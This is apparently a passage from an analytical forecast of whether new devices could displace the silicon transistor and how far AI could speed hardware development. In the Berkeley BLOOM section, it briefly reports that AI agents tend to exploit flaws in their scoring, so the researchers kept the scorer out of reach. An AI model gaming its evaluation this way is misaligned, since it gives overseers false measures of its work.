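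The six technologies took an average of 25 years to reach mass production. Each changed only one part of the silicon transistor, or the tool that prints it, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that replacing the whole device must be harder. They conclude that any idea able to improve chipmaking in the next 20 years is very probably in a laboratory now. They estimate a less than 1% chance that someone will have an unforeseen idea within ten years that improves the transistor's cost or energy efficiency more than tenfold and reaches high-volume production.

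The production dates are accurate to within about a year. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, dates the first production use of EUV to 2019 rather than 2020. Samsung began producing gate-all-around transistors in small volumes in 2022. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected Intel to follow in 2024, but Intel cancelled the process it had planned for that year and moved on to one planned for 2025, according to *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* in Tom's Hardware.

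The starting dates are much less reliable. They come from literature searches that the forecast describes as not exhaustive, so earlier prototypes may exist. They also mark different kinds of event. The EUV count starts when companies began to invest, long before anyone had a working tool. The gate-all-around device that Toshiba built in 1988 was a vertical pillar of silicon, while the version in production is a stack of horizontal sheets. The hafnium count starts with a 1967 paper on metal oxides as gate insulators, which the industry had no use for at the time.

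### Prototypes that waited

Counting from the first prototype can exaggerate how long a technology takes to develop. For most of hafnium oxide's 40 years, no one was trying to replace silicon dioxide, because it is a very good insulator and grows readily on silicon. The search for a thicker substitute became urgent only once chipmakers had thinned the silicon dioxide layer so far that electrons would soon tunnel straight through it, which had happened by the 1990s.

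Immersion lithography, which prints finer lines by putting water under the lens, was also an old idea by the time the industry pursued it. The industry had planned to print finer lines by moving from 193-nanometre to 157-nanometre light, and spent years on the lenses and materials this would take. Around 2002 it began to turn to immersion instead, and production followed about five years later.

A second count can therefore start when serious development of the eventual product began. That starting point is a matter of judgement, and the dates below are approximate.

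| Improvement | Later starting point | Years to production |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | Industry turns to it, 2002 | 5 |
| EUV lithography | ASML's first prototype, 2006 | 13 |
| Strained silicon | First prototypes, 1991 | 12 |
| Hafnium oxide gates | Search for a new insulator, mid-1990s | about 12 |
| Tri-gate transistor | Berkeley's related FinFET, 1998 | 13 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | Samsung's stacked-channel version, 2003 | 19 |

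The median falls from about 25 years to between 12 and 13. The shorter figure is better for forecasting a world where people badly want new hardware, since they would not leave a useful prototype undeveloped for 20 years. It is still a long time given the large effort involved. The Berkeley group, for instance, was responding to a 1996 call from DARPA, the American defence research agency, for 25-nanometre transistors. It won funding, started in 1997 and published results in 1998, but the technology took another 13 years to reach Intel's factories.

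Strong demand did little to speed up EUV lithography. Chipmakers wanted it for years, and Cadence calls the first generation notoriously late, with nine years between the 2010 prototype tool and production. The second generation, called High-NA, uses larger optics to print finer lines and has moved faster. ASML shipped the first system to Intel for research in December 2023, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). In May 2026, ASML's chief executive expected customers to expose their first products on these machines within months, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding the chip roadmap, NVIDIA's expansion, and quantum devices*. If that happened on time, the step from first shipped tool to first products took under three years. High-NA could build on an existing light source, vacuum system and trained workforce, so a device that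 has no such base is more comparable to the first generation of EUV.

According to a footnote, the six were the first major transistor improvements of the past 20 years that came to the author's mind. Selecting them this way could bias the average in either direction. It could be too high because long struggles are memorable, or too low because the list includes only successes. Lithography at 157 nanometres never reached production, and neither did the superconducting computer that IBM abandoned in 1983 after more than a decade of work.

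Some technologies have reached mass production faster, including several in data storage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a new kind of magnetic reading head for disk drives, which took about five years to go from breakthrough to mass production. They add that swapping one thin layer in a head for another is far simpler than reinventing the transistor. Robert Dennard of IBM conceived the one-transistor memory cell in 1966, and chips that used it were on sale by 1973. Toshiba presented a design for flash memory with vertically stacked cells in 2007, and Samsung was mass-producing its own version in 2013. Memory has an advantage because a memory chip repeats one small cell billions of times, while a processor contains many different circuits that must work together.

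A new chip technology can reach mass production in five to seven years if the product is simple and repetitive. A change to the logic transistor typically takes 12 or 13 years once the industry wants it. All these figures are based on work by human researchers, and advanced AI might change that.

### A ladder without its lower rungs

A new device would have to sell as well as reach production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare developing a technology to climbing a ladder. Silicon started up it in the 1960s, when a transistor cost about $1, or $10 in 2022 money. Buyers at that price paid for the research that produced the next, cheaper generation, and this cycle continued for 60 years. By 2022, the same $10 bought about 25 million transistors.

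A new chip technology can't improve gradually through sales, as silicon did, because no one will now buy a transistor that is expensive and performs poorly. Investors would have to fund all of its development until it could compete, with no sales revenue and no customers to point out what needs fixing.

In one thought experiment, a researcher solves every scientific problem of computing with DNA, including cost, reliability, speed and connections to other components. She raises money, buys a factory and presents the first DNA chip in 2027. Getting it into an iPhone would still take years. Her first chips will be poor and expensive. She needs years to scale up production to the volume Apple needs, years to earn enough trust for Apple to rely on her chips, and years to get software written for an entirely different machine. Engineers must also learn how to design phones around the chip's strengths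 and weaknesses. Even then, Apple will have already settled the contents of its next few models, which alone adds about two years.

TSMC has room to cut its prices. Its gross margin in the second quarter of 2022 was about 59%, so it could have cut prices by more than half and still covered its production costs. A rival offering the same performance would therefore have to match those costs to survive a price war, which is much harder than undercutting TSMC's normal prices.

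The story shows how many separate things have to go right, but many of the delays would overlap. Programmers can write software while builders extend the factory, and Apple can run tests during both. A phone is also about the worst product to start with, since it has to handle many kinds of task and sell in the hundreds of millions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognise this, and they expect that if displacement came quickly, it would start with a chip that does only machine learning and plugs into existing data centres. That would require one design, one set of instructions and one kind of customer.

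They still consider this route extremely unlikely, partly because a chip with only one application would miss the economies of scale that make silicon cheap. That objection has weakened since they made it, because the market for AI processors has grown. They estimated that Nvidia's AI processors then used roughly 20,000 wafers a year, a small amount for the chip industry. AI processors are now one of the industry's largest markets, big enough to pay for a factory that makes only them.

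They also allow that a challenger might develop in a different market and enter the main one when it is nearly competitive. ARM processors did this, improving in phones before they competed in laptops. Something similar may be starting inside AI hardware. The roadmap that Always Be Curious describes adds transistors made of indium gallium zinc oxide, a non-silicon compound, to the layer that connects the chips in a package, and adds optical links to the same layer one generation later. Neither would do the main computing, but both would give makers of non-silicon parts a paying customer before their components are good enough to compete with a processor.

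### Three replacements that did happen

Computing's basic hardware has changed several times, and those changes provide a test of the ladder argument. Sales records from the period are incomplete, so the dates when each new technology first made up most new sales are rough estimates.

| Replacement | First product | Most new sales | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum tubes to transistors, in computers | 1957–58 | about 1961 | 3 to 4 |
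| Magnetic-core to semiconductor main memory | 1970 | about 1975 | 5 |
| Bipolar chips to CMOS | 1968 | late 1980s | about 20 |

Vacuum tubes switch current with a heated filament in an evacuated glass bulb. They were bulky, hot and prone to burn out, and a large computer contained thousands. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the transistor in December 1947, but early transistors were expensive and erratic, and computer makers mostly stayed with tubes for another decade. From about 1953, hearing-aid makers paid high prices for mediocre transistors because their customers highly valued small size and long battery life. Portable radios followed in 1954. By the time IBM and its rivals brought out transistor computers, other buyers had financed better transistors, and tube machines disappeared from new product lines within a few years. Many television sets kept tubes into the early 1970s because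 heat and power use mattered less to their owners.

Magnetic-core memory stored each bit in the magnetism of a small ring threaded with wires. Workers had to string the rings together, often under a microscope. Intel's first widely sold memory chip came out in 1970 with no large advantage over core, at a roughly competitive price per bit. But the cost of chip memory fell with every generation, while threading rings could get only a little cheaper. Memory was also easy to swap, since programs didn't depend on how their bits were stored. By 1975, according to Etiemble, the Cray-1's main memory consisted of chips that held 1,024 bits each.

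The change from bipolar transistors to CMOS took much longer, even though the factories were similar. The idea of a field-effect transistor dates from 1926, according to Etiemble, but the version in today's chips, the MOSFET, came from Bell Laboratories in 1959. Chips built from it were denser and cheaper than bipolar ones by 1964, and the first CMOS families appeared in the late 1960s. These were slow, so designers of fast computers stayed with bipolar circuits despite the heat, while CMOS went into watches and calculators, which needed long battery life. Each round of miniaturisation then made CMOS faster, and bipolar chips grew so hot that packing more transistors onto them became impractical. Manufacturers combined both types on one chip, which was expensive, and dropped the combination for digital circuits once CMOS alone was sufficient. IBM kept bipolar processors in its largest computers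 until the 1990s.

The first transistors, memory chips and CMOS chips all found buyers, and the first buyers of transistors and CMOS were outside mainstream computing. This supports the ladder argument, including its exception for challengers that start outside the main market. It fits less well with the rule, shared by Etiemble and by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, that a newcomer must be at least ten times better. Transistors beat tubes by far more than that on power, but memory chips started at about the same price as the incumbent, and CMOS started well behind on speed. Both won because they improved faster than the incumbent for years. A tenfold lead may be what a successful challenger eventually reaches, or what it needs at the start if it has no time to improve gradually.

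The short times in the table also don't apply directly to the present. They start from the first product, ten years after the transistor was invented. A 1950s transistor plant was small compared with a fab that costs over $14 billion, and very few machines had to change.

### An estimate of 0.3%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a probability by multiplying three judgements. They give a 20% chance that by about 2035 someone invents a mass-producible device that beats the transistor on both cost and energy per operation. If that happens, they give a 5% chance that the device is more than ten times better, and if it is, a 30% chance that industry can scale it up within 5 to 15 years.

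0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3%

The last step is generous in one respect, because a device invented in 2035 would have only eight years before the 2043 deadline. The slower half of the 5-to-15-year range would miss it.

Changing the inputs shows which of them keeps the answer so low.

| Assumption | Better device | Over ten times better | Scales in time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 5% | 30% | 0.3% |
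| Scaling is certain | 20% | 5% | 100% | 1% |
| A better device is certain | 100% | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Both of these are certain | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| A tenfold lead is certain, or unnecessary | 20% | 100% | 30% | 6% |
| All three more generous | 40% | 25% | 60% | 6% |

Dropping the tenfold requirement would raise the estimate more than being certain both that a better device will come and that factories will scale it. Even with both certainties, the estimate would be only 5%.

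For the devices that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider, 5% is reasonable. They observe that researchers on new transistors are struggling to achieve even a twofold improvement. The tunnel transistor, which they favour, saves energy by running at a lower voltage. A tenfold saving would require cutting a chip's voltage from 0.7 volts to about 0.22 (0.7 ÷ √10) with no loss of speed. A pilot survey of experts for NNCTA, an American network that assesses critical technologies, also found that controlling the tunnelling properly is expensive because it requires complex, very precise deposition of crystal layers.

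It is less clear that a new device needs a tenfold lead. Memory chips displaced magnetic-core memory without one at the start, but they needed about five years of falling prices, and CMOS needed about 20. A device that arrives in 2035 would have little time to overtake silicon this slowly by 2043, though it could still do so later. The 0.3% forecast therefore covers only displacement by 2043 and is a poor guide to whether silicon will ever be displaced.

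Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that no technology has displaced the silicon transistor in 60 years, but that record alone would not justify an estimate below 1%. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a probability of 1 − 61/81, or about 25%, that silicon will be displaced in the next 20 years. That figure shouldn't be adopted either, because the rule assumes complete ignorance about the candidate technologies, but it shows that the pessimism rests on engineering knowledge rather than on the record.

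They also cite the lack of investors. By April 2023, shares in the quantum computing firms D-Wave and Rigetti had fallen 95% since the companies went public. The shares then rose many times over in late 2024 and 2025, even though quantum computers had not become competitive for ordinary work, so share prices are weak evidence either way.

Finally, it is unclear what the 0.3% covers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance that something superior to the transistor takes over, and they use "transistor" to mean a field-effect transistor of any material. But their list of alternatives includes carbon nanotube transistors, which are also field-effect transistors. If nanotubes replaced silicon in the channel of most processors, silicon would be displaced under the definition used here, but their forecast could still count as correct.

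### What chip experts and roadmaps expect

The same ambiguity affects the experts whom Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote. For the transistor's 75th anniversary, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked seven specialists what transistors would be like in 2047, its 100th anniversary. StatNano (2022) reproduces the article, "The Transistor of 2047". Sri Samavedam of imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with the leading chipmakers, said that a concept usually takes about 20 years to get from demonstration to manufacturing. He thought it safe to assume that laboratories had already demonstrated the switches of 2047. Tsu-Jae King Liu, who helped to demonstrate the FinFET at Berkeley, agreed. Her colleague Sayeef Salahuddin did not think the transistor of 2047 existed yet, but he thought its shape was predictable.

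They nearly all agreed that transistors would remain the most important element in computing, that quantum computers would not challenge them by 2047, and that transistors would probably still switch using the field effect.

They were less sure that silicon would remain the channel material. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote the article's statement that the channel of most devices will still be silicon, but shorten the rest to a bracketed "other semiconductors". The full passage names silicon-germanium and germanium as the possible exceptions, and adds that many chips may use materials that seem exotic today, including two-dimensional semiconductors and carbon nanotubes. Salahuddin expected the choice to depend on which material is most compatible with the rest of the device. The article is good evidence that the field-effect transistor will survive to 2047, and somewhat weaker evidence that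 most transistors will still have silicon channels.

Imec's May 2026 roadmap runs from today's 2nm generation to A2, nominally 0.2nm, in about 2041. It uses gate-all-around transistors through about 2031. Around 2033, chipmakers may start stacking the two types of transistor that logic circuits need, forming a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). The channels would still be silicon.

The gains along this path are modest. Tom's Hardware gives the two dimensions that set the size of a basic logic cell. By 2038, the spacing between gates shrinks from 48 to 39 nanometres and the height of the cell from 132 to 50. The cell's area falls from 6,336 to 1,950 square nanometres, so a chip would fit about 3.2 times as much logic in the same space after 12 years. King Liu forecast 10 trillion transistors per square centimetre for 2047, about 400 times the density TSMC forecast for its 2nm generation.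 Imec's figures imply much slower growth, and only many stacked layers of transistors could make up the difference. Slow progress in silicon makes it easier for a challenger to catch up.

Roadmaps have predicted the end of traditional transistor shrinking too early, and new devices tend to arrive later than planned. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* describes an international roadmap that expected traditional shrinking to end by about 2024 because there would be no room to make contact with the transistors. Imec still expects the spacing between gates to shrink until about 2030. An earlier imec roadmap had stacked transistors arriving in 2028, five years before the date now planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*. LaPedus (2024), in *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs*, warned that stacked transistors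 may never appear if the industry can't solve the remaining cost and manufacturing problems.

In the last and most relevant entry, the A2 generation, imec expects sheets a few atoms thick to replace silicon in the channel. According to imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, this is because silicon channels shorter than 10 nanometres must also be thinner than 10 nanometres to stop current leaking when the transistor is off, and electrons move much less easily in silicon that thin. The transistor then passes too little current when it is on. Two-dimensional semiconductors such as tungsten disulphide avoid this problem.

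The chip industry's plan includes replacing the silicon channel in leading-edge chips in about 2041, using existing fabs. Researchers in Lausanne reported a transistor with a single layer of molybdenum disulphide in 2011, so getting from the lab to production would take about 30 years. Most new computing capacity would switch some years after the first chips, if at all.

Even 2041 may be too early. In February 2023, imec expected the 0.2nm generation in 2036. A later version of its roadmap, covered in PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap*, gave 2039. With the move to 2041, the date has slipped five years in little more than three. Korean engineers have instead made their target more ambitious. Their 2024 roadmap called for 0.3nm chips by 2040, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2040*, and Wang and Fan report in *South Korea charts road to 0.2nm chips by 2040* that the next edition is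 aiming for 0.2nm by the same year.

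## How far AI could shorten the development of new hardware

A change to the logic transistor has typically taken 12 or 13 years, with people doing the work. AI that thinks faster than engineers, or that companies can run in far greater numbers, would shorten the thinking parts of that work. The rest is physical, and the second premise of the fast argument depends on how much physical work there is.

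### Thinking work and physical work

A team that wants to turn nanotube transistors into a commercial processor starts with design. It chooses the shape of the transistor, arranges transistors into circuits and lays out the circuits on the chip. All of this is mental work done on computers.

Simulation also runs on computers, but it takes computing time as well as thought. The standard method for calculating how electrons behave in a material takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of atoms, so a model with ten times as many atoms takes about 1,000 times as long. Engineers therefore simulate small, idealized pieces of a device. Real devices often fail because of effects these simulations leave out, such as charge trapped at the boundary between a nanotube and its insulator.

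To find such problems, the team has to make devices and measure them. Engineers then tune the process, adjusting hundreds of manufacturing steps until nearly every device on every wafer works. They can choose each new setting by reasoning, but they have to process another wafer to find out whether the choice was good.

The last step is qualification, in which the team shows customers that the chip will last. Nobody waits ten years for this. Engineers run the chips hot, because heat speeds up ageing by a factor of about:

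e^[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Eₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly a kind of failure depends on temperature. A common industry test keeps 231 chips running at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. For a failure with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, in a chip that normally runs at 55 °C, the factor is about 78, so the test represents almost nine years of use. At 0.5 electronvolts, the same test represents only 2.6 years. A team developing a new kind of transistor doesn't know the activation energy until it has run chips at several temperatures and waited for some to fail. An AI could plan those tests in seconds, but it would still have to wait for the chips to fail.

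### What remains when thinking takes no time

Suppose that developing a new device takes 20 years, and that half of this is physical work that has to happen in sequence. If AI makes the thinking s times faster, the programme takes:

10 + 10/s years

If thinking is ten times faster, development takes 11 years. If it is a hundred times faster, development takes 10.1 years, and even unlimited speed leaves 10 years. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase, and any further speedup saves at most one more year.

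The physical share matters far more, and the figure of one half is only an assumption. A share of a quarter would leave a minimum of five years, and three quarters would leave 15. The starting figure of 20 years is also questionable, because some prototypes waited until the industry wanted them. With a starting figure of 12 years and a physical share of half, the minimum would be six years.

The physical part could also become faster. Suppose a test wafer takes three months to go through the line and the team needs 20 experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. The experiments would then take five years. The team can shorten that time in three ways.

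A team can run experiments in parallel. Suppose each experiment tests one setting, such as a temperature, and shows whether the best value is higher or lower. Each experiment then halves the remaining range, and 20 in a row narrow it about a millionfold. If the team instead tests 31 settings at once, they divide the range into 32 parts, and the results show which part contains the best value. One round then narrows the range as much as five halvings, so four rounds are enough. In general, the number of rounds is 20 ÷ log₂(m + 1), where m is the number of settings per round. Because of the logarithm, reducing the number of rounds further requires many more tests. Four rounds of 31 settings take 124 tests in all, while two rounds of 1,023 settings take 2,046.

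Better simulation could remove some experiments. Companies develop a process on a small production line called a pilot line, and a faster pilot line could shorten the remaining experiments. Wafers spend much of their time in a fab waiting for machines, so a line with spare machines can move them through more quickly.

| Change | Rounds | Months per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3 | 5 years |
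| Simulation replaces half the experiments | 10 | 3 | 2½ years |
| Pilot line three times as fast | 20 | 1 | 20 months |
| 31 settings tested at once | 4 | 3 | 1 year |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 2 months |

Two months is far too optimistic for a real programme. The calculation assumes that the team already knows which setting to vary, but with a new device the team often doesn't. If the transistors fail for an unforeseen reason, the team has to see the failure before it can design the next test, and a thousand wafers run in parallel would all fail from the same fault. But the table shows that the time needed for a long sequence of experiments can be reduced. An AI-run programme with plenty of pilot lines could take well under five years. The main constraint would then be the pilot lines, which somebody has to build and equip first.

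### The chip-technology feedback loop

Forethought argues that hardware could progress quickly because better chips can run more and better AI. If AI did all the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, it would produce better chips, which would run more AI researchers to improve the chips again. Forethought calls this the chip technology feedback loop and distinguishes it from the loop in which robots build more factories.

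Whether progress in such a loop speeds up depends on a number called r. It is how many times the output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from historical data in which a doubling of all inputs to hardware research went with about five doublings of computation per dollar, a 32-fold improvement. They then adjust it:

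- Thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs, so for thinking alone r is about 3.
- Better hardware also allows companies to train more capable AI, which might double r to about 6.
- The easiest improvements come first, which brings it down to perhaps 4.

They lower their estimate a little further because many experts think current chipmaking methods are close to their limits. They still think the result is comfortably above 1, and they see a very roughly 65% chance that this loop alone would accelerate. They call the note rough, and it leaves out regulation and other human obstacles.

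The weak step is the one from 5 to 3, which assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If r were 3 for thinking alone, a thousandfold increase in thinking (about ten doublings) would give 30 doublings of computation per dollar, a billionfold improvement, with no more experiments than before. Energy efficiency can improve only about a millionfold before it reaches the Landauer limit. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall as technology nears its limits, so their view doesn't imply a billionfold improvement. But the historical ratio comes from decades in which the industry ran more experiments as it hired more researchers, so we can't use it to predict what happens when only the thinking increases.

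The loop also has delays. Forethought assumes it takes months to bring a new technology into factories and many months to make a useful stock of new chips. AI can't make a cycle shorter than these delays without shortening the delays themselves, which Forethought expects it to do eventually.

The delays vary widely within hardware research. A fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once. An improved lithography machine from ASML has to be built and installed first, and basic materials science can take very long to affect production. Forethought doubts that the slowest work would hold back the loop, since chip design and lithography seem to drive more of the progress. That is a fair point about AI chips in general, but it counts against fast displacement of silicon, because a transistor made of nanotubes or molybdenum disulphide begins as materials science. The loop could run quickly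 for years on improvements to silicon alone.

### Agents that design processors

AI has made its clearest advances in chip design, where a computer can check most of the work. A new chip normally takes 18 to 36 months and over $400 million to reach manufacture, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) in *Design Conductor 2.0*. They work for Verkor, which builds AI agents for chip design. In their earlier report, *Design Conductor* (2026), their system turned a 219-word description into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor would be about as fast as a 2011 Intel Celeron.

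The newer version, which uses AI models released in April 2026, handles tasks 80 times larger by the company's count. In 80 hours, it used a published description of a compression method to design a language-model accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units. The team knew of no existing hardware for that method that the AI could have copied. The system fitted its design to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. It also found and fixed a faulty approximation in one of the arithmetic units it had designed. However, Krishna and colleagues had few simulation servers, so they could test the complete language model only on very short texts, and they told the system to ignore error handling. A bug in a finished chip is expensive because one set of the masks that carry a 2nm chip's pattern costs more than $30 million.

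The best-documented result comes from Berkeley, where Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026, *From Seed to BLOOM*) used AI agents to improve BOOM, an open-source processor core that researchers had developed for more than a decade. Some agents looked for changes to particular parts of the core, others shortened its slowest signal paths, and others merged the best designs. After less than a month, the core did 85% more work per clock tick and could run at a 27% faster clock, which together made it 2.34 times as fast. The team checked this by running a standard set of test programs, about 30 trillion instructions in total, on an FPGA simulator. They also kept the scoring system out of the agents' reach, because agents in such experiments tend to exploit flaws in the scoring.

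The new core is 33% larger, so its speed per unit of area rose to about 1.76 times the original (2.34 ÷ 1.33). Earlier versions of BOOM were comparable to low-end mobile processors, which left more room for improvement than a leading commercial core would. The month also excludes the many months that Cui and colleagues spent building and testing the system. The agents measured clock speed with an open, two-decade-old 130nm process because confidentiality agreements prevented the team from showing them data for advanced processes.

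People still direct some of this work. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), LLM agents wrote and verified the RISC-V processor designs, while a human set the goals, proposed the main directions and decided when to stop.

The start-up Ricursive is more ambitious, and its co-founder Anna Goldie speaks of designing a chip in a week instead of six months to two years, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* notes that the company had no commercial chip or public benchmark results when investors valued it at $4 billion early in 2026.

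If Goldie is right, a silicon chip that took 24 months to design and three to make would take a little over three months in all. The gain for a new kind of transistor would be much smaller, because circuit design is only part of its development. None of these projects invented a device or tuned a manufacturing process, and their results come from simulations, layouts and FPGAs rather than newly manufactured chips.

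*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues for scepticism even about design, because optimising logic and placing circuits are NP-hard problems, for which no known method finds the best answer in reasonable time in every case. This is true but proves little, because engineers have never needed the perfect layout, and the Berkeley agents more than doubled a core's speed without one.

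### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Claims about AI in hardware are hard to check when a company owns the evidence, and Google's AlphaChip is the best example. AlphaChip does macro placement, which means deciding where a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays, should go to keep the wires short. It places the blocks one by one, receives a score for wire length and crowding, and learns from many attempts. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

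Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, reviewed the paper and wrote a commentary on it for *Nature*. His group later tried to reproduce the method and reported in February 2023 that it did no better than older ones. That September the journal retracted the commentary because Kahng had changed his assessment, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) objected that the San Diego group had not run the method properly. The group revised its tests to meet the objections and described the changes in a later version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023).

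| Google's objection | The revised test |
|---|---|
| The program had no practice on earlier chips | Used Google's own pre-trained model, and also trained one by Google's instructions |
| It had 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512 | Used 256, and allowed longer runs |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the training rounds and repeated failed runs |
| The test circuits used old 45nm and 12nm processes | Added 7nm circuits |

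Cheng and colleagues still found AlphaChip worse than human layouts and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps mostly those that help. Both needed far less computing than AlphaChip. On three of the test circuits, a commercial program from Cadence produced wires 13%, 30% and 8% shorter than AlphaChip's. The human layouts had shorter wires than AlphaChip's on two of these circuits and wires of about the same length on the third.

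Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is internal. In a blind comparison on 20 blocks of its own AI processors, experts preferred AlphaChip to one commercial program by 13 to 4 and to another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of processors, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. Goldie and colleagues consider it absurd to think the company would spoil a multi-billion-dollar product to defend a research paper. They say software licences forbid them from publishing comparisons with the commercial programs. *Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand with an addendum.

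Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Kahng was the senior author of a rival placement program, and Goldie and Mirhoseini went on to found Ricursive. An outside researcher, Patrick Madden, called the San Diego work "a sincere best effort" in Communications of the ACM. Google's record shows that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough for production, but not that they beat the best alternatives. The layouts did not beat those alternatives in the comparisons outsiders could run. The title of *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) suggests that specialists still treat expert quality as a goal.

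Who is right in this dispute has little bearing on how quickly silicon could be displaced. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* mentions a 6.2% cut in wire length on one Google chip and calls such gains worthwhile but one-off. The dispute matters more as a warning about evidence. It has lasted for years even though a computer can score the task, and most claims about new materials and processes are harder to check.

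### AI in process development and materials laboratories

The most careful test of AI in process development is *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, published in 2023 by Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes equipment for fabs. They simulated plasma etching, which cuts deep, narrow holes into a wafer, and asked engineers and algorithms to find settings that produced the right hole, with a price on each trial. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Algorithms that started from scratch usually did worse. When the engineer did the rough search and an algorithm took over for the fine adjustment, the cost fell to about $52,000.

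Halving the number of trials is useful, but it is far less than a tenfold gain, and the result comes from a simulation of a single step. Today's AI models contain far more information about etching than those algorithms did, so they might not need an engineer to start them off, but they would still need the trials. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* describes chipmakers as largely ignoring theory and trying many small changes. To the extent that this is true, much of the work is physical.

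Automated laboratories can speed up the physical part of development. In 2025 a group led by Milad Abolhasani at North Carolina State University reported a robotic system that makes quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light. Earlier systems mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to finish and then measured the product. The new one changes the mixture continuously and takes a measurement every half second, which yields at least ten times as much data in the same time. But it relies on a reaction in a thin stream of liquid that finishes within minutes, while a transistor has to go through hundreds of steps before anyone can measure it.

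Claims of new materials have fared worse under scrutiny. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a list of 381,000 new crystals that its GNoME program predicted to be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence in the list of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many contained scarce radioactive elements. The same year, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known materials whose atoms were less neatly ordered than predicted. The robots did make the samples, but the automated analysis misidentified them.

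A widely quoted paper from late 2024 claimed that AI tools had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. MIT, where the author was a student, said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

The failures were mostly in checking, which better AI can do better, so there is room for rapid improvement. But even when a new crystal is stable, a chipmaker still needs to know whether it grows evenly across a wafer, survives the later manufacturing steps and makes good electrical contact with metal.

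### How much thinking a new kind of computer would take

In debates on LessWrong, Jacob Cannell estimated that finding an entirely new path to much better computing hardware would take roughly as much intellectual work as people have put into present foundry technology. He concluded that an AI slightly cleverer than people could not invent such hardware in a short time.

Critics replied that the world makes poor use of its brainpower, since only a tiny fraction of people work on chips and many average workers can't replace one expert. As an illustration of what their reply requires, if the chip industry employed an average of 200,000 researchers over 60 years, they did 12 million person-years of work. Ten million AI workers, each as good as one of those researchers and no faster, would do the same amount of work in about 14 months.

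Whether anyone could run ten million AI workers depends on how much hardware each one needs. Cannell supposed in the same debate that matching one human brain might take ten graphics processors and 10 kilowatts. At that rate the workforce would need 100 million processors and 100 gigawatts, the power of a thousand 100-megawatt data centres. With one processor per worker, it would need ten million processors. So even if Cannell's estimate is right, the project is delayed only until AI labour is cheap. His estimate is a good argument against a single clever program in a laboratory, which was his target, but it is much weaker if the economy is full of AI researchers.

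However, the comparison of person-years has a flaw that favours the critics. The industry learned much of what it knows from failed wafers, and engineers spent many of those 12 million person-years studying the results. Ten million new researchers would run out of results to study long before the 14 months were over, unless the laboratories and pilot lines expanded too.

### Estimating one technology at a time

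Epoch AI proposed in July 2026 that researchers replace general arguments of this kind with estimates for particular technologies. A forecaster would define one technology concretely, state assumptions about AI, and work out how long that AI would take to develop the technology or what resources it would need. The assumptions might include how many AI workers exist, how fast they think and what machines they can use. The forecaster could then vary them to see which ones matter. Epoch AI found only one public example of such an estimate, Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant robots.

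Denain and Ho argue that even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, a forecaster can start by considering a billion AIs at the level of top human experts. If those could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Showing that the expert-level AIs would fail doesn't rule out success by smarter ones, but it does identify what the smarter ones would have to do differently.

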